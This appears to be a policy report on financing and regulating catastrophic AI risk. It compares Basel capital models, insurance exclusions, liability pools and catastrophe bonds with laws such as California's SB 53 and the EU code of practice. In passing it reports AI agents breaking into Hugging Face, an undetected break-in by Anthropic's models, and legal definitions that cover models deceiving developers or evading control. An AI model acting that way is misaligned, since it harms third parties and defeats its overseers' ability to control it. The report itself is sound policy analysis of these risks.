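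### How one parameter multiplies the capital

*Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (Peters, 2013) describes rare, severe losses as contributing most to capital. In a very bad year, a single loss usually makes up nearly all of the total. The single-loss approximation uses this fact to avoid the simulation. If a bank has ten losses a year, the yearly total it exceeds once in 1,000 years is roughly equal to the size that only one in 10,000 of its losses exceeds.

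To find that size, the bank needs a formula for severity. A common choice is the Pareto distribution, in which

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^(1/ξ)

where m is the smallest loss the bank records and ξ is the tail index. A higher index means that very large losses are more common. Setting the chance to 1 in 10,000 and solving for x gives

capital ≈ m × 10,000^ξ

If the bank records losses from $10,000 upwards, the results are:

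| Tail index | How often a loss exceeds $1 million | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | once in 32 years | $15.8 million |
| 0.9 | once in 17 years | $39.8 million |
| 1.0 | once in 10 years | $100 million |

Raising the index from 0.8 to 1.0 therefore multiplies the capital by about 6.3. The bank can't reliably determine from its records which value is right. Basel II required five years of data, which here means 50 losses. If the bank estimates an index of 0.8 from them, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.02, and the corresponding capital ranges from $2 million to $122 million.

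That range assumes that the Pareto formula is correct. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* lists nine families of distributions that people fit to such losses, and two of them can match a bank's ordinary losses about equally well but give very different figures for the worst year in 1,000. The approximation also adds its own error. The Basel Committee used a version of it, which *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) calls reasonable, while warning that its accuracy depends on the distribution.

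Expected shortfall does not solve the problem, because at a tail index of 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, and so is the average of the worst losses. *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Model for Operational Risk* (2011) cites the €4.9 billion loss at the French bank Société Générale as a reason to consider models with an infinite average.

Banks used scenarios to make up for the missing data, but these required a different kind of guess. Suppose the bank with an index of 0.8 asks its managers how often to expect a rogue trader to lose $50 million. If they say once in 500 years, the required capital rises from $15.8 million to $50 million, but if they say once in 2,000 years, it rises only to about $28 million. No manager has the experience to choose between those two frequencies, and managers who want a lower capital requirement have a reason to prefer the second.

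### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

The committee proposed ending the advanced approach in March 2016 and did so in its final reforms of December 2017. It said that operational risk capital had not covered the losses some banks suffered during and after the financial crisis, and that many of those losses came from misconduct and poor controls, which are difficult to model. It also said that the approach was complex and that banks used such different methods that investors and supervisors could not compare the results.

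Backtesting couldn't show which models were good. A bank with an accurate model has about a 1 per cent chance of losses exceeding its figure at least once in ten years. If losses exceed the figure ten times as often as they should, that chance is still only 10 per cent. For trading losses, by contrast, a supervisor gets 250 daily comparisons a year.

The replacement is a standard formula based on a measure of the bank's size, which is calculated from its interest, fee and trading income. The formula takes 12 per cent of the first €1 billion, 15 per cent of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 per cent of the rest. For a bank with €2 billion of such income, this gives a capital requirement of €270 million. A multiplier then adjusts the requirement for the bank's average annual losses over the past ten years. For this bank, the multiplier is 1 if those losses average €18 million.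 If the average is twice that, the requirement rises by 24 per cent, to €335 million.

The formula is stable and anyone with the bank's accounts can check it, but it is crude. National authorities may fix the multiplier at 1, as the European Union and the United Kingdom have done. Two banks there with the same income need the same capital, even if one has excellent controls and the other loses money to fraud every month.

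Banks kept the parts of the exercise that didn't depend on the thousand-year figure. Under the new standard, larger banks are still expected to have ten years of reliable loss records, and banks still use scenarios in stress tests and in their own assessments of how much capital they need. In a workshop on rogue trading, for example, a bank might discover that nobody checks cancelled trades. It can fix that without knowing whether the fraud would happen once in 500 years or once in 2,000.

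### Estimating losses that have never happened

AI developers have even less data than banks had, because the catastrophes their policies describe have never occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same model of frequency and severity and points out that the model needs a list of what could go wrong. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the last two groups.

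Under one proposal, one team would write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat the process regularly to include more of the events they had not yet imagined. Keeping them separate is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a vivid scenario may come to think it likely. Banks separate risk staff from traders for a similar reason.

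Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover there. This shows that they can estimate the severity of an event that has never happened, which is the easier half of the problem. Because the government specifies the attack, the precedent provides no method for estimating how often one would happen.

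### Exclusions and the cover now on sale

More than 90 per cent of the AI risks that insurance covers fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to the broker Aon, as cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The industry calls this "silent" cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far.

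Insurers have begun to limit coverage for AI-related losses. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude any claim connected with the use of AI in any form. Verisk writes the policy language that most American business insurers use, and its new standard forms took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

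By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have one. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, and Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" and plans to advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them.

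Insurers worry most that many customers will claim at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Suppose 10,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of claiming it all. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the businesses' failures are independent, it will pay more than about $130 million only once in 1,000 years. If they all use the same model and fail together, it will pay $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs about 75 times as much money to cover its claims in all but one year in 1,000.

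Past claims give insurers little help in pricing rare AI losses. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that false or misleading information dominated recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Such cases can help an insurer estimate the cost of a defamation claim, but they contain almost no information about the losses if a model helps someone build a weapon.

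Some insurers sell AI-specific cover, but within narrow limits. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Some policies apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most language models. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it does not exist. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but Anthropic describes the same shortage in its filings.

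### Test results as a condition of cover

An insurer that covers AI errors has to estimate how often they happen, which gives it a reason to test the product. According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), underwriters now ask for bias tests, evaluation results and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. Mondaq's *Insuring AI* also lists audit trails and records of how a company monitors performance.

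The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, has turned such demands into a standard called AIUC-1. It applies to AI agents that businesses sell or use, and covers areas such as security, reliability and data protection. Auditors check an agent against the standard, and insurers use the results to help decide whether to cover it and at what price, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers.

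Review of AI tests by insurers is a promising form of validation, because an insurer that accepts a bad test loses its own money. How carefully it checks should depend on how much it can lose. An insurer with a policy limit of $50 million has good reason to examine whether a customer service agent invents refunds, but much less reason to investigate a risk of $50 billion in damage, because it would pay only a thousandth of that.

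Insurance can also discourage honesty. David Halbreich, an insurance lawyer interviewed by Help Net Security, warned that an insurer may treat statements in a company's application as guarantees and refuse to pay if one was wrong. A mistake like the one about contractors' filters in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report could leave a company without cover when it needed it. This encourages companies to check their statements carefully, but also to make them vaguer. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers might in some circumstances use an internally reported safety problem to deny cover for executives' personal liability. Executives who expected this would have a reason to prevent such reports.

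### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount. Insurance of $300 million would cover a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement that year. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Anthropic was paying for such settlements partly with its own funds.

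OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money and discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Reuters could not verify the report. Captives are common in mining and oil, and *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes how they are spreading to the physical risks of AI data centres. A captive makes a company save in advance, but it brings in no outside money or independent judgement of the risk. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and then faced a $5 billion claim, it would still have to find the other $4 billion.

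Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In the filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warned that "no single insurer", and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also warned investors that it could face large uninsured losses.

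Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its November share sale, with a private placement, raised another $107.3 billion. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic can use its cash to pay damages only if it hasn't already spent it. A capital requirement would prevent the company from letting its cash fall below a set level.

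No frontier developer is publicly known to have used a risk measure to calculate how much capital to hold against AI harm. Holding capital for this purpose has not visibly reached even the first stage on the scale of adoption.

### Harm that falls on other people

A bank's capital absorbs the bank's own losses, whereas catastrophic harm from AI would fall mainly on people with no connection to the developer. The developer would pay for that harm only if a court or a law required it to, and only up to the value of its assets.

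A company's owners can lose no more than its assets, which weakens their incentive to prevent larger losses. Take a company with assets of $100 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million. Safeguards that cost $200 million a year and halve the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. They would save the owners $50 million, so on financial grounds alone the company would not buy them.

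A high share price does little to help a company compensate victims. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, but it cannot pay victims with its market value, most of which would probably disappear after a catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. American agencies have valued a life at roughly $10 million when weighing the cost of safety rules. At that value, one million deaths would come to $10 trillion, and compensation is a poor remedy for death in any case.

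Financial rules are therefore most useful for harms that are large but still payable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the most that private insurers could cover in the low tens of billions of dollars, and describes much larger losses, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure, as all but uninsurable. Above that level, an approval gate can stop the company from taking the risk, which money cannot do.

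### Compulsory insurance and a nuclear-style pool

Nuclear power faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that frontier AI developers accept liability on similar terms for the most serious incidents:

- **Strict.** Victims would not have to prove that the developer was negligent.
- **Exclusive.** The developer alone would be liable, so insurers would not have to cover its suppliers and customers for the same event.
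- **Limited.** The law would cap the total, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

Bankruptcy already limits what a company's owners can lose, so a legal cap on liability is less of a gift to the industry than it looks. If the law capped the liability of the $100 billion company at $200 billion and required it to insure the full amount, a fair premium would be at least $200 million a year, twice the owners' expected annual loss without the rule. The insurer could also charge less for a safer model. But $200 billion of cover would be hard to find, because insurers would struggle to provide even $20 billion.

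The American nuclear industry supplements private insurance with a shared pool. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to more than $16 billion. They pay only after an accident, so nobody has to calculate the probability of one to set the size of the fund. Each operator also has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe.

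The pool includes more than 90 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Five of them could raise $16 billion by paying $3.2 billion each, which companies as rich as Anthropic could afford. To cover $1 trillion, they would owe $200 billion each, just as the accident was frightening their investors and customers. A pool of developers could therefore add useful cover for mid-sized catastrophes but could not pay for the worst ones.

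*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that the developers would own together. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in the field. Developers understand each other's systems better than an ordinary insurer does, but they are rivals. A member might use a safety review to slow a competitor, or all the members might agree on lax standards so they can release models sooner.

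Some people in the insurance industry want the American government to pay for losses above a certain level. This would make private cover easier to sell because insurers would know their maximum loss. But unless the government charged developers for the guarantee, taxpayers would bear the largest risks and developers would have no added reason to reduce them.

### Catastrophe bonds

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also predicts new ways to raise money outside the insurance industry to cover losses from AI catastrophes. Catastrophe bonds already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond expires, they lose some or all of the money, which goes towards paying for the damage. Otherwise they get it back.

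A developer might raise $10 billion this way by paying investors 4 percentage points above the normal rate, or $400 million a year. If investors believed the chance of a disaster was 1 per cent a year, their expected annual loss would be $100 million, and the other $300 million would be their reward for taking the risk. The fund would hold the full amount from the start, so compensation for victims would not depend on the developer's solvency. Outsiders could also use the price to judge roughly how dangerous investors thought the company was, although they could not separate the estimated danger from investors' dislike of uncertainty.

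Defining the disaster is the hard part. Earthquake bonds can use the magnitude and location that seismologists measure, which a model's developer could not influence. AI has no equivalent measurement. A bond might pay when damage from a model exceeds $1 billion, but someone would have to establish that the model caused it. Even OpenAI needed four days after the attack on Hugging Face became public to trace it to its own agents. If an epidemic began with a model's advice to an unknown person, the cause might never be clear.

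### Setting a capital requirement for developers

A regulator could also require developers to hold capital, as banks must. If it copied the advanced measurement approach, it would need a frequency and a tail index for catastrophic incidents. The table applies the single-loss approximation to incidents that cost at least $1 billion. All the inputs are invented because there are no data to estimate them from.

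| Tail index | Capital if such an incident happens once in 20 years | Capital if once in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $23 billion | $40 billion |
| 1.0 | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| 1.2 | $109 billion | $251 billion |

The highest figure is eleven times the lowest. Anthropic's cash at the end of September would have met five of the six requirements but fallen far short of the other. Neither a company arguing for a tail index of 0.8 nor a regulator arguing for 1.2 could prove its case. The Basel Committee abandoned banks' models even though banks had data on thousands of real losses, so a requirement based on developers' own models would be hard to defend.

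The alternative is a simple formula like the one that replaced those models. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had about $35 billion of revenue in the year to September 2026. A charge of 15 per cent, the rate that Basel II's simplest method applied to a bank's gross income, would come to about $5.3 billion. That much capital would pay for many ordinary accidents, and the formula would be easy to enforce. But the charge would depend on revenue rather than on how dangerous a company's models are, so a small company with a model as dangerous as Anthropic's would hold almost no capital.

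The regulator could fix part of this by charging more for models with a higher danger grade, say 15 per cent of revenue at OpenAI's High level and 30 per cent at Critical. For a company of Anthropic's size, a grade of High instead of Critical would free $5.3 billion for other uses. Developers currently assign these grades themselves, so the regulator would need someone else to check them.

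## Laws, audits and the companies' own thresholds

Developers choose their own thresholds and grade their own models, and the first laws on frontier AI mostly leave both to them. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their thresholds and keep to them. In August 2026 the European Union gained the power to fine developers for managing severe risks badly, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws caps the risk a model may pose. In November 2026 California's governor and a committee of British MPs both proposed that government set the standards itself.

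| Rule | Applies from | Who chooses the thresholds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | May 2024 | The company, with government input "as appropriate" | No named body |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The company | The state's attorney general and its emergency office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The company, within the code's requirements | The European Commission |
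| White House accord (voluntary) | September 2026 | The company | An outside auditor |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The company | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The company | Independent auditors, every year |

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, made safety promises in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. It also promises not to develop or release a model if safeguards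 cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

The companies could base their thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk or other factors, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". xAI, one of the sixteen companies, now falls short of this because its public framework of June 2026 contains no values that an outsider could compare with a test score.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. The company now has to delay a model only in certain competitive situations, which is difficult to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain. The commitments let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did, but don't clearly allow them to drop that promise. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether the rewrite breaks the commitments, and a breach carries no penalty. Yoshua Bengio,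 a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments at the time but said regulation would have to accompany them.

At the end of the summit, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that international meetings have since turned towards investment and adoption. In late 2026, the British prime minister was still urging countries to agree on safeguards, with a deadline of November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

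### California's penalty for breaking one's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It follows the "trust but verify" approach described in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors.

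The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

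This definition sets how severe the harm must be but not the maximum acceptable probability, and a risk threshold needs both. One developer could tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident each year and another only 1 in 1,000,000, and both could write frameworks that meet the law.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic, with revenue of about $35 billion a year, takes in $1 million every 15 minutes. A lawsuit could cost a company much more than the fine by driving away customers and taking up managers' time, but the fine alone would not persuade a company to postpone a profitable release.

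The rule also makes it risky to write a precise framework. Suppose company A promises not to release a model that answers more than 5 per cent of a set of dangerous questions, and company B promises not to release one with "unacceptable" risk. Both then release models that answer 7 per cent. The attorney general has a clear case against A, but B can argue that it considered 7 per cent acceptable. Any company's lawyers would see this advantage in vague limits, though there is no evidence that fear of a penalty led xAI to drop its numerical ones.

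A company can also write one document for the law and another for its own decisions, as OpenAI did in May 2026. Bank supervisors guarded against this in 1996 by requiring banks to manage their trading with the same value-at-risk model they used to calculate their capital requirements.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened California's bill. An earlier draft would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but the final law dropped this requirement.

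### What has to be reported

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline does not help if the developer fails to notice the incident. The first break-in by Anthropic's models, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. The loss of control or theft of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone or, as far as is known, doing $1 billion of damage. So OpenAI might have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived it in this way. Wiblin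 says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack. If the suit relies on SB 53, it will be an early test of what the law covers.

The most detailed review of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in ineffective rules if they act early but may be too late to prevent harm if they wait for better evidence. The law is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design the safeguards and disclose the results because they know the most about their models, and public bodies check their claims.

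Singer and colleagues defend this design as a first step but say California still has much to do. It must build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and decide how detailed a framework must be. These gaps mainly concern the "verify" half of the approach, so a year of SB 53 has shown that a state can make companies publish, but much less about whether it can check what they publish. One of the review's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the work, but they are another sign that few experts in the field are independent of the companies.

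### Risk tiers in the European Union

Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* calls the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing law to SB 53. The EU Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

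The Act doesn't specify how to do this. A code of practice published in July 2025 provides the details, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but has to find its own way to prove it.

The safety chapter requires a developer to set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance. For each risk, the developer divides model ability into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements to the model. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

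Suppose a developer defines its cyber tiers by how many steps a model completes in the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model that completes fewer than 16 steps is in tier 1, 16 to 31 is tier 2, and all 32 is tier 3, which requires vetted access. The developer applies the tier 3 safeguards from 28 steps to leave a margin. The Commission can then ask why the margin is four steps and whether testers gave the model enough computing power, which it could not ask a company that promised only to avoid severe risk.

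The code also specifies four risks that a developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the code required its signatories to assess manipulation. A common list stops a company from avoiding an assessment by leaving a risk out of its own framework, which is a clear improvement on California's law.

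Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives signatories little reason to look hard for them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion of revenue, the maximum is $1.05 billion, about a thousand times California's penalty for one violation. The Commission also receives fuller documents than the public does, so it may see limits that a company such as xAI leaves out of its published framework.

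The code still lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. A regulator can reject a bad justification, but two developers can give good justifications for very different levels.

### New York, Illinois and the new auditors

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text closer to SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so its staff have experience examining firms whose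 risk figures affect their own costs.

Illinois adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. These will be the first regular outside checks that an American state requires of frontier developers, but their value depends on whether a company's framework sets limits that an auditor can test. An auditor can rerun a test against a numerical limit. If the framework instead requires staff to judge that a model does not give "significant" help with a weapon, the auditor can establish only that they met, saw the results and recorded a decision. A company could therefore pass the audit because it documented a bad judgement well, as Michael Power warned could happen in banks.

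Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with how quickly the industry builds models. Anthropic has recently finished a powerful internal model about every six weeks, and at that pace it would finish eight or nine between audits.

Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's warning that evaluators sign contracts with the developers whose products they assess. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an auditor that offends one may lose a fifth of its possible customers.

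In September 2026 California passed two laws to deal with this. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out their terms:

- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not have an interest that could impair their objectivity or evaluate their own earlier work. They may not assign a person who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months, and they must keep their records for ten years.
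- SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of government-approved "independent verification organizations".

Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, but an order from Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward some of the laws' deadlines by about a year. Neither law requires developers to be audited. They have an incentive to get an audit because it may reduce their legal liability if their AI does harm, but they could choose the most lenient auditor unless the state checks the auditors' work. Having the state choose the auditor and collect the fee from developers would reduce this risk.

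### The White House accord

The American federal government has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes it as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

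None of the three measures limits how dangerous a model may be. They also require little new from the most advanced signatories. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. The company's November agreements with outside assessors are the most substantial step by a signatory since the accord, but they carry out a pledge that chief executive Sam Altman made more than two weeks before signing it. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports before the accord. The measures could matter more at companies that had less outside review, but there is so far no public evidence that the accord has caused a change at those companies.

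The government can also intervene without a threshold. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. These interventions were faster than any of the laws above and had a larger immediate effect than a $1 million fine. But the companies and the public had no written standard for when the government would act or what would satisfy it.

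### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Britain has no frontier AI law, but its AI Security Institute is one of the strongest government teams for testing AI. The institute depends on companies' cooperation for access to models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The first is that no one has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

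Developers assured the House of Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs found that companies use different thresholds and that each judges whether its own systems meet them. The assurances therefore mean little, because each company decides what counts as unsafe.

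The committee wants to divide the work among three bodies. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the rules, with powers to demand independent checks, pause training, and delay or forbid a release. Keeping the institute out of enforcement is sensible, because companies may tell a scientific partner things they would not volunteer to a body that can punish them. But the regulator would then need its own experts to check what the institute and the companies told it.

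Ministers could borrow the British nuclear regulators' figure for a broadly acceptable risk of death, 1 in 1,000,000 a year for a member of the public. Suppose they applied this to an AI catastrophe that would kill one million of Britain's 69 million people. Each person would have a 1 in 69 chance of dying in it, so the catastrophe could happen at most once in about 14,500 years:

1 in 1,000,000 = yearly chance of catastrophe × (1 ÷ 69)

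yearly chance = 69 in 1,000,000, or about 1 in 14,500

Ministers can make the political decision to set such a figure, but nobody has solved the scientific problem of showing that a model meets it. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves. No comparable records exist for the ways a model might cause a disaster.

IBTimes UK reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four safeguards, including human control, incident reporting and independent assessment of how well companies manage their risks. As reported, none of them sets a limit, so his plan is closer to California's current law than to the committee's proposal.

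### Setting the number or checking the method

A regulator can set a number that firms must meet, or it can let each firm use its own method and check that method. The 1996 rule on banks' trading capital combined the two, with the Basel Committee setting the standard and banks building their own models. AI laws let developers use their own methods but set no comparable standard. A bank supervisor could count the days on which losses exceeded the model's value-at-risk (VaR) estimate, but a Californian official has no equivalent figure for judging a developer's framework.

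The main argument for having the regulator set the threshold is that the public bears most of the harm, while the company gains from taking the risk. A company also has reason to worry that it will lose customers if its threshold is stricter than its rivals'. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote exceptions into their policies that depend on what competitors do, and a common limit would remove much of the need for them. A common limit would also be easier to enforce, because a company could not meet it by rewording its own framework.

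Legislators may choose a bad measure and then be unable to change it. The computing thresholds in existing laws show how this can happen. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. A model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today is above California's threshold, but a year later a developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. The law would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as dangerous. California must review its definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass any change.

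Test scores become outdated even faster. By May 2026 METR could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a 24-hour limit written into law that January would have been unenforceable within months. A legal limit would also give every developer a reason to train for the test.

In comments on draft American guidance, GovAI, a British research institute, argued that a comparison of estimated risk with a risk threshold should not determine whether a developer may release a model. It recommended a wider choice of thresholds, including ones based on a model's capabilities, and a safety case before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

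Checking a firm's own method avoids locking in a poor measure, and lets the firm adopt a better test as soon as one exists. But this approach works only if the checker understands the method, has access to the evidence and can reject the result. METR's reviews of Anthropic came closest to meeting the first two conditions, but METR has no power to stop a model. If there are no data to test the firms' methods, the regulator may have to abandon them, as the Basel Committee did with banks' models for operational risk.

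Existing knowledge supports combining the two approaches. A law could fix the list of dangers, the severity of harm that counts and the steps a company must take when a model crosses a threshold. A technical body could choose the tests, revise them every few months and publish a minimum threshold that companies may tighten but not weaken. This would stop a company from loosening its own limit just before a release, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

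That body could sit outside government. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested one modelled on FINRA, through which American securities firms regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. Industry staff would understand the models, but they would also be setting rules for their employers and their employers' rivals. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency with wider powers over technology companies.

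### California's proposed limits

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that would move California towards setting limits. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent assessors would test models throughout training, development and release.
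- The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to develop more advanced AI.

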